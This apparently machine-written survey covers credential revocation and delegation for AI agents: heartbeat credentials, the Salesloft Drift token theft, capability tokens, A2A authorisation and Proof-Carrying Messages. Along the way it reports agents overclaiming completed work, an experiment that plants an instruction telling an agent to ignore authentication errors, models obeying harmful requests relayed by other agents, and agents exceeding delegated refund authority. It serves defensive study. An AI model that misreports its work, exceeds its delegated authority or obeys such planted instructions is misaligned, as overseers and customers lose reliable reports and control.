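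Gateways did better when they received pushed events and could also recover missing ones from each other and from a readable log. All of them then received the revocation, and each admitted fewer than one outdated call on average. Gateways that only polled a signed log also all received it, but each admitted about 50 outdated calls first. The repair scheme sent about eight messages per gateway, compared with six for polling. With half of the gateways cut off, it needed 9.5, which exceeded the limit Liu and colleagues had set in advance. These figures come from simplified models of each method, not from working products.

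Receivers can at least avoid recording a failed check as a "yes" or a "no". In *BVI*, Pothapala, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose a way for a phone to check whether a caller who claims to be from a bank holds a credential from that bank. The phone treats three kinds of failure differently. A revoked credential suggests a former employee or a stolen key, so the phone treats the call as hostile. An expired one is often just an oversight, so the phone withholds the "verified" mark but doesn't treat the call as hostile. If the phone can't reach the revocation record, it reports that the status is unknown.

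A person who hears "unknown" can decide to call the bank back, but an agent needs a rule, and a sensible rule depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrongly accepted refund may be impossible to recover, while a delayed one is an annoyance, so the payments agent should hold the refund and try the status check again. If the request were only to look up a delivery date, accepting a token that was in good standing five minutes ago would probably do little harm. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that a system doing high-impact work can pause new calls until the gateways' receipts arrive, but they don't recommend one policy for everything.

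The worst arrangement is for the shop to fail open without having chosen to or knowing that it does. This happens if a programmer writes code that catches the connection error and carries on.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

With pushed events, a receiver that hears nothing assumes the credential is still good, so a revoked agent keeps working if the message is lost. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) instead describes a credential that works only while somebody keeps vouching for it.

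The design is for agents that start other agents. Suppose the assistant company runs a coordinating agent, the parent, which starts a separate agent for each customer, the children. It works like this:

1. When the parent creates a child, it gives the child a key pair and a credential. The credential contains a hash that ties the child to the parent's heartbeat key.
2. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs a short message containing the number of the current 10-second interval. This is the heartbeat, and the children receive copies.
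3. When a child contacts the shop, the shop sends it a random challenge. The child signs the challenge together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The shop checks that the heartbeat is no more than three intervals old, that the parent's key signed it, that the child's credential belongs to that parent, and that the child's own signature is valid.

The shop needs only its clock and the parent's public key, which it must have obtained beforehand. The company dismisses all the children by stopping the parent. No message has to reach the shop or the children, because the last heartbeat becomes too old.

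A child can go on working for at most the maximum age of a heartbeat, plus one interval, plus any difference between the clocks. With the recommended settings, that is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, or 41 if the clocks are a second apart. An agent making 10 calls a minute would get about seven calls through, compared with up to 50 on a 5-minute token.

The shop makes all of these checks alone, but news of a withdrawal must still come from outside, and here the heartbeat provides it. The sender can safely deliver the heartbeat because it can't make one without the parent's private key.

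Deochake tested the scheme with five worker agents running on GPT-4o mini, using shorter intervals that gave a limit of 20 seconds. After he shut down their coordinator, workers with ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds he watched them. Workers that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in the first 12 seconds and none after that. In another test, he planted an instruction in a worker's input telling it to ignore authentication errors and keep going. The worker tried ten more calls after the cut-off, but all failed. An agent restrained only by safety filters made 20 successful calls under the same instruction.

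Deochake describes the improvement over OAuth as 90-fold, comparing 40 seconds with the one-hour life of a token that nobody checks for revocation. Against a 5-minute token, the improvement is about sevenfold, which is still useful. The overhead is also low. A heartbeat is 168 bytes, so sending one to 1,000 agents every 10 seconds uses about 16 kilobytes a second, and the shop's check takes a fraction of a millisecond.

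The main drawback is that receivers refuse honest agents that miss their heartbeats. In a simulation that dropped 10 per cent of heartbeats at random, receivers wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of requests, rising to 1.24 per cent when it dropped 30 per cent. Real outages are seldom so evenly spread. If the parent's network connection fails for 40 seconds, all its children stop at once, and the shop can't distinguish this from a deliberate shutdown. The parent can hand out some heartbeats in advance to cover short interruptions, but the children can also use those after a shutdown, so the time limit gets longer.

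The shop also depends on its clock being accurate. If the clock is 30 seconds slow, revoked agents can keep working for 70 seconds instead of 40. Deochake argues that this is a good tradeoff, because administrators can measure a clock's drift, whereas a receiver may not detect that it has lost its connection.

Dismissing one agent out of a thousand looks harder than Deochake suggests. The parent is supposed to stop sending heartbeats to that child and let its last one go stale. But in the published algorithms the heartbeat contains nothing specific to a child, so every child gets the same one. A dismissed child could copy a fresh heartbeat from a sibling and continue. This matters in the refund example, where the customer dismissed a single agent while the assistant company's other agents kept running. Including the child's name in each heartbeat would fix the problem, but the parent would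 have to sign a thousand messages every interval instead of one.

Anyone who steals the parent's heartbeat key can produce heartbeats forever. The company then has to tell every receiver to stop accepting that key, which requires a working connection and brings back all the problems of delivering messages. Deochake's defence is to keep the key in secure hardware.

The 40 seconds begin when somebody shuts down the parent. Deochake notes that the total exposure also includes the time it takes to discover that something is wrong.

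### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

That time can be far longer than any token's lifetime. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its maker, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that let Drift pass the results to other services. The most important of these was Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

An intruder was in Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June 2025, and later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens, according to the company statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report by Google's security researchers, give the dates of what followed:

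- From 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August, the thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems.
- On 9 August, the thief used tokens from another Drift connection to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.
- On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.
- On 28 August, investigators confirmed the theft of the email tokens. Google revoked them.

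Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports Larsen's remark that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. Salesforce's own software had no flaw. The tokens were genuine and worked because nobody had withdrawn them.

The Salesforce tokens were revoked twelve days after their first known use, and the email tokens nineteen days after theirs. None of the methods for announcing a revocation could have shortened those delays. If Salesforce had queried a status server on every request, the server would have returned "active" until the revocation. Short-lived access tokens would have helped only if the intruder had no way to renew them. Binding the tokens to a key might have made them useless to the intruder, provided that Drift kept the key somewhere the intruder couldn't use it.

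Victims often fail to notice this kind of attack because the intruder stays within the access that the legitimate user already had, so little looks out of place, according to Joshua Wright of the security firm Counter Hack (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2025).

After Salesloft acted, its customers still had to work out which tokens to revoke. Its 20 August notice asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but Krebs on Security points out that the notice gave no sign that anyone had stolen them. The thief also had tokens for hundreds of other services, including Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Revoking the Salesforce tokens did not invalidate these, and companies were still rushing to revoke them at the start of September.

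Revocation could not stop some of the damage. Larsen and colleagues found that the thief searched the exported records for passwords and cloud access keys that customers had pasted into support cases and other files. Those credentials were unrelated to Drift, and each one kept working until its owner realised it was in the stolen data and changed it.

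## Was the sender authorised to ask for this?

Suppose the refund token is current and names the payments agent as its audience, and a signature shows that agent-5512 sent the request. The shop still doesn't know whether the customer wants a refund. The customer may have only asked the agent to find out when the parcel would arrive, and the agent may have decided that a refund would be simpler.

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) separates authentication, which answers "Who said this?", from authorisation, which answers "Who is trusted to access this?" In its model, a guard protects each file or service by identifying who made a request, then looking that party up in a list of who may do what. The shop's list might let the customer who placed order 81 ask for its refund. Agent-5512 isn't on the list, so the payments agent needs a reason to treat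 Agent-5512's request as the customer's.

### The "speaks for" relation

Lampson and colleagues say that A "speaks for" B if, whenever A says something, we can believe that B says it too. A key speaks for its owner in this sense. If A speaks for B and B speaks for C, then A speaks for C.

Their handoff rule governs who can create a link. B can appoint anyone to speak for B, and so can anyone who already speaks for B. An outsider's statement that somebody speaks for B counts for nothing. For the refund, the full argument would be:

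```
1. The customer's key speaks for the customer.
2. The customer's key says:
      the assistant company speaks for the customer.
3. The company's key speaks for the assistant company.
4. The company's key says:
      agent-5512's key speaks for the customer.
5. Agent-5512's key says:
      refund $120 on order 81.
```

Therefore the customer says: refund $120 on order 81.
```

The shop has line 3 in its settings. A token tied to the agent's key can supply line 4, and a signed message supplies line 5. Line 1 is doubtful because the shop may know the customer only by a password, and the shop has nothing for line 2. Without line 2, the assistant company is only quoting the customer. Lampson and colleagues have a separate symbol for quoting and warn that the quoted party may never have made the statement, because the quoter could be mistaken or lying.

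The shop can decide to assume line 2, for example after signing a contract in which the assistant company pays for any refund its customers didn't ask for. That is a reasonable way to do business, but the shop is then relying on the contract rather than on anything in the token.

Taken literally, "speaks for" is also too strong, because an agent that spoke for the customer could close the customer's account. Lampson and colleagues mention a version limited to certain statements, such as requests to read one file. They also define a weaker party, "B for A", which means B acting on A's behalf. A has to delegate and B has to accept, and the guard can see both names. The shop could then let the customer claim a refund of any size but limit "agent-5512 for the customer" to $200. In their system a delegation lasts about 30 minutes unless A renews it, and the whole argument expires as soon as any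 of its premises does.

### The confused deputy

The payments agent serves every customer, so the shop lets it refund any order. Suppose agent-5512 asks for a refund on order 82, which belongs to somebody else. The payments agent identifies the sender correctly and calls the shop's refund tool with its own credential. The tool checks whether the payments agent may refund order 82, finds that it may, and pays.

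The payments agent is a confused deputy, a term from Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could give it the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

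Hardy goes through the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in its own directory, but some users were authorised to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to state whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

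Hardy's answer was the capability, a reference that identifies a thing and carries permission to use it. The user hands the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing file has no such capability to hand over. GNU's glossary entry *confused deputy* describes the problem as a possible consequence of separating designation from authorisation.

The shop could do the same by giving each customer a signed refund permit with the order. Agent-5512 would pass the permit for order 81 to the payments agent, which would pass it to the refund tool in place of an order number. The tool refunds only the order the permit identifies, so Agent-5512 can't use this permit to get a refund for order 82. An easier fix is for the tool to check that the order belongs to the customer in question. This also works if the programmer remembers to include the check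 in every tool and the payments agent reports the right customer.

### Exchanging one token for another

MCP forbids the payments agent to forward the customer's token to the payment processor, so the agent needs another way to show who it is working for. OAuth does this through token exchange, standardised as RFC 8693.

1. The payments agent sends an authorisation server two tokens. One represents the customer, and the other identifies the payments agent.
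2. The server checks both and decides whether to allow the combination.
3. It issues a new token whose subject is still the customer. An "act" claim, short for actor, names the payments agent.

If agent-5512 had made an exchange of its own beforehand, the new token would contain both steps:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-307",
  "aud": "https://api.processor.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
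    "act": { "sub": "agent-5512" }
  }
}
```

The payments agent is acting for customer 307, and agent-5512 acted before it. The processor can now apply a rule about this customer instead of one about everything the payments agent may do.

However, it has to ignore agent-5512 when it decides. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* quotes the standard's rule that access decisions may use only the outer claims and the current actor, and that earlier actors are "informational only". The last server signs the token as a whole, but nobody signs the individual steps. The write-up argues that a dishonest agent with several customers could mix tokens from separate jobs and get an honest server to sign a history that never happened. It reports no attack on a real system, but the worry is fair because investigators would naturally use such a history to find out who was responsible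 for a bad refund. A token can include an optional claim, "may_act", that lists who may act for its subject. This keeps unlisted agents out of the chain but doesn't stop a listed agent from misbehaving.

In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose rules for preserving and checking the whole path. By June 2026 the proposal had six variants, which differ partly in how much of the path they disclose. McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards don't represent actors consistently across different kinds of token.

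In RFC 8693, "sub" identifies the party being acted for and "act" identifies the party acting. A new draft, *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026), uses the same two claims the other way round, with "sub" as the agent that receives authority and "act" as the agent that gave it. A receiver that applied the RFC 8693 rule to one of these tokens would reverse the roles. The draft's reference software doesn't issue such tokens yet, so there is still time to change the draft.

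Token exchange also requires, at every step, a server that trusts the previous issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026), a draft that expired in August 2026, would reduce the number of requests by collecting all the permissions a job might need and asking the user once. But an agent that is still looking up a parcel would then already hold permission to claim refunds. *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (IETF, 2026) partly limits this by capping the permissions of a group of agents, including the number of accesses. No member's permissions may be broader than the group's.

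### Tokens that holders can only narrow

An agent that delegates part of a job to a helper should give the helper less authority than it has itself. With an ordinary JWT it can't do this alone, because any change invalidates the issuer's signature. Two token designs let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer.

The issuer of a macaroon, a type of token introduced in 2014, computes a code from a secret key and the token's identifier. To add a restriction, the holder uses the current code as the key for computing a new code over the restriction, and passes on only the new one. Nobody can feasibly work back from the new code to the old, so the next holder can't remove the restriction. A receiver that knows the secret key checks the macaroon by recomputing the whole series of codes and comparing the last one with the code it received. Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that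 every receiver able to check a macaroon could therefore also forge one.

Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures. A Biscuit token is a series of blocks, each containing the public key used to verify the next block's signature. A receiver needs only the issuer's public key to check the series. The restrictions are written in Datalog, a small logic language, so they can express conditions such as "only these two tools" or "no more than 50 cents".

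### A $200 limit that becomes $120

Suppose the customer lets agent-5512 claim up to $200 on order 81. The agent works out that the refund should be $120 and gives the job to a helper. In simplified form, the helper sends the shop this:

```
Block 0, signed with the customer's key
  holder:   agent-5512's key
  allows:   refund at payments.shop.example,
            order 81, up to $200
  expires:  10:30

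Block 1, signed with agent-5512's key
  holder:   the helper's key
  allows:   refund at payments.shop.example,
            order 81, up to $120
  expires:  10:10

Request, signed with the helper's key at 10:04
  refund $120 on order 81
```

The payments agent makes five checks:

1. The key that signed block 0 belongs to the customer who placed order 81, according to the shop's records.
2. Every signature is valid, and each signing key is the "holder" key in the block above.
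3. Block 1 allows nothing that block 0 doesn't.
4. Neither block has expired.
5. The request is within the limits of block 1.

This request passes. Now suppose agent-5512 writes $500 in block 1 and the helper asks for $300. The signatures are valid and $300 is less than $500, so a shop that read only the last block would pay. The third check fails because $500 is more than the $200 limit in block 0. Biscuit can also reject the request by applying the limits in all the blocks at once, since $300 is over the limit in block 0.

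The helper might instead try to get the $200 limit back by deleting block 1. Block 0 is still genuine, but its holder is agent-5512 and the request is signed with the helper's key, so the second check fails. The same check stops anyone who copies the chain without having a link of their own.

Agent-5512 could also write 11:00 as the expiry time of block 1. At 10:45 that block would still look valid, although the permission it came from expired at 10:30. The payments agent catches this by following the rule about the shortest-lived premise and checking the expiry time of every block.

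The payments agent can run all of these checks alone once it has the customer's key, but they don't limit the total across chains. Agent-5512 could create two helpers and give each a $120 block, and both chains would pass, for a total of $240. The shop can prevent this by adding up its refunds on order 81. If the customer had instead allowed $200 of spending at any shop, two shops could each accept a valid chain without knowing about the other's sale.

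The first check is also difficult because few customers have a signing key that a shop would recognise, so the assistant company would probably sign block 0 in the customer's name. Line 2 of the earlier argument would then be missing again, unless the chain starts from a recorded human approval.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash has built a working version of this idea, the Agent Identity Protocol. It has two token formats. The compact one is a signed JWT for a single step, with added claims for a budget and how many times agents may delegate. The chained one is a Biscuit token for longer paths. Its first block sets the limits, and each later block names who delegated to whom, narrows the permissions and gives a reason. The agent that does the work can add a final block with the result and the cost, but both are only its own account.

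The client sends the token with every MCP call in a special header, or in the metadata of an A2A task. Prakash measured these costs on one laptop:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of a compact token | 356 bytes |
| Size of a chained token, from no delegations to five | 444 to 2,196 bytes (Python), 520 to 2,448 (Rust) |
| Time to check a compact token | 0.189 ms (Python), 0.049 ms (Rust) |
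| Time to check a chained token with five delegations | 0.447 ms (Python), 0.745 ms (Rust) |
| Time added to an MCP call | 0.22 ms compact, 0.18 ms chained |
| Time added to a two-agent job using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms |

The language model takes nearly all the time, so speed is no reason to skip signature checks. These tests didn't include traffic between separate machines, though. A receiver that handles a request from an agent for the first time may have to fetch a file with the agent's public key from the agent's domain, which would probably take longer than all the cryptography.

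The security test is less informative. Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. All of them succeeded when requests were unsigned. Plain JWTs stopped four of the six kinds of attack, but not delegating too many times or leaving the reason blank. They have no limit on delegation and no field for a reason, so they could hardly have enforced either. The protocol's rule about reasons is also weak, because it requires only that the field not be empty. Repeating each attack 100 times adds little when the software applies fixed rules. A comparison with a real OAuth system would be more useful, and Prakash lists one as future work.

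Prakash argues that the public-key file is safe even if an attacker takes over the domain, because the agent signs the file with its own key. As with the look-alike Agent Card, the signature protects only a receiver that already knows the key.

The budget limits a single token, and other software has to keep the running total. The protocol also has no working revocation. Prakash recommends tokens that last less than an hour, but acknowledges that someone who copies a token can replay it before it expires unless another layer prevents this.

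### When an A2A agent asks for permission

An agent sometimes finds out halfway through a task that it needs more permission than it started with. Suppose the shop requires the cardholder's approval for refunds over $100. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the payments agent pause its Task by moving it to the state TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED, with a message explaining what it needs. The customer's agent can answer, refuse, or ask somebody else. If it is working on a Task for another agent, it can pause that Task in the same way, and the request moves up the chain until it reaches a person.

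The customer taps "approve". According to AGNTCY, the working draft of August 2026 states that A2A doesn't define what the approval covers, what form it takes, how long it is valid or how anyone can revoke it. Agents must not treat the change of state as permission for anything, or assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same Task. If the customer's agent added "and order 83 as well", the payments agent would need a rule from the agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension to A2A before it could pay.

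The specification recommends sending the credential straight to the agent that asked for it, over a secure channel outside A2A. An agent that receives its credential this way may resume work at once, and a client that isn't watching the Task may not detect this. If the credential goes back through a chain of agents instead, each of them can read it, so the specification advises encrypting it and tying it to the agent that asked. MuleSoft, which sells gateway software, documents an older arrangement in which the access token is part of the message itself.

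AGNTCY points out that no field in an A2A message names the operation the sender wants. The payments agent has to infer "refund" from ordinary text, so a gateway in front of it has no operation name to check against a list of permitted operations. AGNTCY proposes an optional declaration of the operation, such as "refund, order 81". The sender writes the declaration, so the receiver may use it only to narrow what the sender could already do.

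AGNTCY also describes a token that would tie an approval to one Task, one agent's key and one named action. This would suit the refund well, but AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet. Even with one, the receiving server could check only the action and not the purpose of the job, which the customer would know but which is recorded as free text. Others are working on the form of the evidence. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) describes a way to ask for credentials signed by independent third parties during a task, and a2aproject's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) is an experimental extension for doing so.

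### Does the shop need to know who is asking?

For the five checks on the $120 chain, the shop needs the customer's key and an unbroken series of signatures. It doesn't need to know who made agent-5512 or what the helper is called. In one computer security tradition, access should generally work this way. Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces the tradition back to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. A later branch is SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure), whose certificates can give a permission directly to a key without naming the key's owner. Lampson, who helped develop "speaks for", also co-wrote *SPKI Certificate Theory*, according to the bibliography of *Capability Myths Demolished*.

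The case for this view is strong when the request is narrow. A cloakroom attendant gives a coat to whoever has the ticket. Similarly, if the shop issued a permit to refund order 81 only to the original card, it could honour the permit without keeping a list of agents or learning which assistant each customer uses. Knowing the agent's name wouldn't add much, because a well-known agent can still ask for the wrong refund.

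Hardy, who worked for the company that made the capability system KeyKOS, reports that capability systems were usually smaller than systems built on access lists, because capabilities replaced several other mechanisms. He also warns that systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both. Prakash's tokens will have to avoid this problem, because they combine named agents with narrowing permissions.

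The other side of the debate focuses on who is responsible when something goes wrong. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, argues that every act between separate parties must be traceable to a durable, legally capable person or organisation, because agents are short-lived and can't bear responsibility. Liu cites two American laws on electronic transactions and a 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracting, which attribute the actions of automated systems to the people behind them. Liu considers this principle settled but says the evidence needed to apply it is often missing. If a credential names nobody, the receiver has nobody to hold responsible.

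The shop can cancel a permit by its serial number without knowing who has it, so revocation is a weaker argument for names than it first appears. A name becomes useful when the problem involves more than one permit. If fifty fraudulent claims arrive in a week, the shop will want to know whether they came through the same assistant company, and it can't block that company's other permits unless each permit records where it came from.

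The two sides are partly talking about different parties. Liu wants a name for the person or company behind the agent, and expects the agents to be interchangeable. Liu also lets a party disclose its identity in stages, so not every request has to include the name. The shop could reasonably pay $120 to the original card based on a permit alone. Before sending the money to a new account, it should know which company will repay it if it turns out the customer never asked for it.

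## Should a receiver believe what an authenticated agent says?

Suppose the refund request has passed every check so far, and agent-5512's permissions allow a refund of up to $200 on order 81. The message also gives a reason: "The parcel never arrived. I checked with the parcel company at 10:03." The signature shows that these sentences came from agent-5512, but it would be just as valid if agent-5512 had never contacted the parcel company.

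An agent can send a false statement even if the company behind it is honest. Planted text may have steered it, as happened to Ash, or it may misreport what it did. In both cases it signs the statement with its own valid key.

### How often agents misreport their own work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. They asked each agent to report what it had covered, then compared the report with the record of its tool calls. Nobody put the agents under pressure or told them to hide anything, and all the files fitted in the models' working memory.

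In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open at least one of the files. This test was lenient, since seeing a single line of a file counted as opening it. The final report was misleading in 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs. About two thirds of the misleading reports explicitly claimed a complete review, and the rest did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

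An agent that looks up one parcel has less tedious work to skip than one that reviews a pile of files, so these rates may not apply to refunds. But they show that false reports don't require an attacker. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-checked ten fixes that agents in a working system claimed to have made, and 40 per cent of the claims about code failed. Ten claims are too few to estimate a rate. The more useful point is that an agent that reads about a new safeguard may skip its own precautions.

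Reading the message more carefully is unlikely to help much. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models tried to spot false claims of completion. Confident wording swayed the models, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Honest agents can also pass on false evidence. In experiments reported in *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), they sometimes kept relaying a deceiver's false evidence after the deceiver had left the group. If they had signed their messages, that evidence would have carried their signatures.

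### Evidence that the agent cannot write

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol in which an agent backs up its claims with records that someone else wrote.

1. A separate service, the signer, holds all the keys and keeps a log that the agent cannot write to. Before the agent calls a tool, the signer decides whether to allow the call and logs the decision.
2. If the call needs a person's approval, the signer asks the person and logs the question and the answer.
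3. For important calls, another program runs the tool and reports the result directly to the signer. The agent can also run tools itself and report the results, but the signer marks those records as the agent's own word.
4. To send a message, the agent picks out the log records that support its claims. The signer adds the time and a nonce, then signs the whole message. It refuses to sign in any other agent's name.
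5. The receiver checks the signature, the records and whether the message is a replay, using public keys it already holds. It then marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed.

The receiver can check that a record is in the log without seeing the rest. The signer hashes every record, then hashes the results together in pairs until one hash remains, and signs that final hash. The agent sends the record with the other hashes needed to recompute the final one. A log of nine records takes up to four extra hashes, and a log of a million takes about 20. If anyone changes the record, the recomputed hash won't match the signed one.

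A claim is proven only if a record that doesn't depend on the agent's word shows exactly what the agent claims. It is unproven if the agent attached no evidence or only its own report, or if the receiver can't tell whether the record matches. It fails if the evidence is invalid or contradicts the claim. One failed claim is enough to reject the message. If no claim fails but some are unproven, the receiver should treat the unproven ones as the agent's word.

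Ghosh's example is also a $120 refund on order 81. A person called Alice has approved refunds of up to $200 on that order.

| What the agent sends | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A $120 refund request, with records of Alice's approval | accept | the records prove the approval |
| The same, plus "the refund tests passed" without records | accept as unproven | the test result is only the agent's word |
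| The same request, with one record's hash altered | reject | the hash doesn't match the record |
| A $500 refund request, with records of Alice's approval | reject | the amount is over $200 |

Matching records to claims is hard because the agent names its own calls. It could ask to read a file, name that call "refund-81-approved", and get Alice to approve it. An early draft of the protocol would have accepted this as proof that Alice approved the refund. The current version requires three linked records, which show the call the agent proposed, the question the signer asked and the answer Alice gave. The protocol also rejects any claim based on the command `pytest || true`, because it reports success whether or not the tests pass.

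Authority also starts from a recorded approval. The signer issues a first permission only after a named person approves its exact terms, and the permission lasts at most 24 hours. Agents can pass on narrower versions, like the narrowing tokens described earlier, but they never hold signing keys. The signer checks each new version before signing it, and the receiver checks the whole chain again. If the shop trusts the signer's record of the approval, this fills the gap in the earlier argument about agent-5512, which did not show that the customer had decided to delegate.

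### A test with 712 false messages

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real program runs, including software tests, web requests, file writes and approvals. Of these, 712 were false or used invalid proof. They fell into 16 classes, such as invented events, failures reported as successes, forged records, replays, widened permissions and look-alike web addresses. Ghosh labelled each message according to what had happened.

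The existing methods in the comparison included plain A2A, signed Agent Cards and signed HTTP messages, which appeared earlier, as well as SCITT and AP2. SCITT is a standard for recording signed statements in a tamper-evident log. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, uses signed mandates that record who authorised a purchase, within what limits and until when.

| Method | False messages accepted, out of 712 | What it catches |
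|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 | nothing |
| A2A with signed Agent Cards | 712 | nothing |
| Signed HTTP messages with replay checks | 682 | 30 of the 50 replays |
| SCITT receipts | 550 | mainly forged or missing log records |
| AP2 mandates | 504 | mainly false claims of authority |
| AP2, SCITT and signed HTTP messages together | 365 | anything that at least one of them catches |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 | everything except some outdated evidence |

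A signed Agent Card doesn't help a receiver detect false or replayed messages, because the signature covers only the card. Signing the messages doesn't help when the sender itself is lying. The replay checks missed 20 replays that arrived after the receiver had restarted or discarded its record of the original message.

SCITT confirms that a record is in the log but doesn't check whether the record supports the claim, so a sender can attach a genuine record of one test as evidence for another. AP2 mandates cover who authorised what, so AP2 accepted all 450 false claims about tests, web requests and files. All three methods together accepted about half of the false messages because they don't require a claim to match a record that someone other than the sender wrote. They also refused 16 of the 83 honest messages. Proof-Carrying Messages refused 2 of these and marked 12 as unproven.

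Ghosh designed the protocol, the test and the classes of false message, so the comparison favours the new protocol. The existing methods were represented by models built from their specifications, which Ghosh added after seeing the first results. Most of these methods were never meant to check whether a test passed, so their high scores mainly show what they leave unchecked. The AP2 figure is probably too favourable to AP2, because its model rejected some false approvals only when the test messages lacked certain data. Ghosh's best estimate for a faithful version is 553.

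The score of 10 also comes from a test that Ghosh had already used to improve the protocol. In the first full run, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 false messages. Ghosh fixed the flaws this revealed, including one that let an agent use approval for a $5 refund to request $50, then added messages and ran the test again. The protocol might do worse on kinds of deception that Ghosh didn't think of. Besides the 10 false messages it fully accepted, it marked another 76 as unproven without rejecting them, so a receiver that treated unproven messages as accepted would have acted on 86.

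Ghosh set four hypotheses beforehand, and two failed:

- The protocol would accept no false messages. It accepted 10.
- It would prove at least 99 per cent of honest claims that had independent records. It proved 76 of 78, or 97.4 per cent. In the other two cases a website had answered "not found", which the log recorded as an error even though the agent had reached the site.
- It would never prove a claim that rested only on the agent's own report. It marked all 72 such claims as unproven.
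- Two separately written programs would reach the same result on every message. They did.

### True records of things that have since changed

All ten accepted false claims relied on true records. In five, a set of tests had passed and then failed after the code changed, but the sender attached the record of the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender had written a file twice and attached the record of the first version.

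As with revocation, an old record can't show what has happened since, and the sender can leave out later records that would undermine its case. Permissions have this weakness too. The protocol has no way to revoke them, so the payments agent could keep accepting Alice's permission for up to a day after she changed her mind.

The receiver can limit the risk by refusing old evidence, judging its age by the oldest record because a sender can always add a newer one. If the receiver also has the file that the claim is about, it can hash its own copy and compare the hashes. Ghosh proposes that in a later version the signer should also write the position of the agent's latest log record into each message. The agent would then have to include every record since the event it cites, adding about one kilobyte per record. This would reveal a later failure in the same run, but not a change that another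 program made.

### Who runs the signer?

The receiver now has to trust the signer instead of the agent. Ghosh acknowledges that a receiver can check that the signer signed a record, but not that the record is correct. In the current version, one key signs the messages, the permissions and the log, so anyone who steals it can forge all three. Outside witnesses can countersign the log, which makes it harder to rewrite, but they don't countersign messages or permissions.

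If the assistant company runs the signer, the protocol protects the shop against a hijacked or careless agent, but not against the company itself, which could log an approval that Alice never gave. The shop could ask for more than one signer. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this protection by the smallest number of signers an attacker has to compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. The number is one if a single signer is enough, and two if the rule requires any two out of three. This assumes that the signers are independent, because two signers that share a key, or an administrator with access to both, offer little more protection than one.

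The protocol also cannot prove the statement that matters most to the shop, that the parcel was missing. It has only four kinds of claim: that a test passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a certain internet host, and that it wrote a certain file. The payments agent could confirm that agent-5512 had connected to the parcel company, but not what the company replied. A statement signed by the parcel company would be better evidence. Ghosh describes another design in which the service an agent calls signs a receipt, although the receipt is meant for the agent's owner to inspect. Such receipts require every service involved to cooperate, while Proof-Carrying Messages does not.

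### Do language models obey other agents more than users?

In many systems, a language model decides how much to trust a sender's unproven claim. The best-known evidence that models trust other agents too much comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether 18 models would run a harmful program. Seventeen did so when a user asked directly, 15 when the request was hidden in a document, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

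The results only weakly support this conclusion. A model counted as vulnerable if it complied even once in up to 18 attempts, so the totals don't show how readily each model obeyed. The difference between users and agents comes from one model, Llama 4. The setups also differed in more than the sender. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions, and the request reached it as a bare command, so it may have complied because of its job or the wording.

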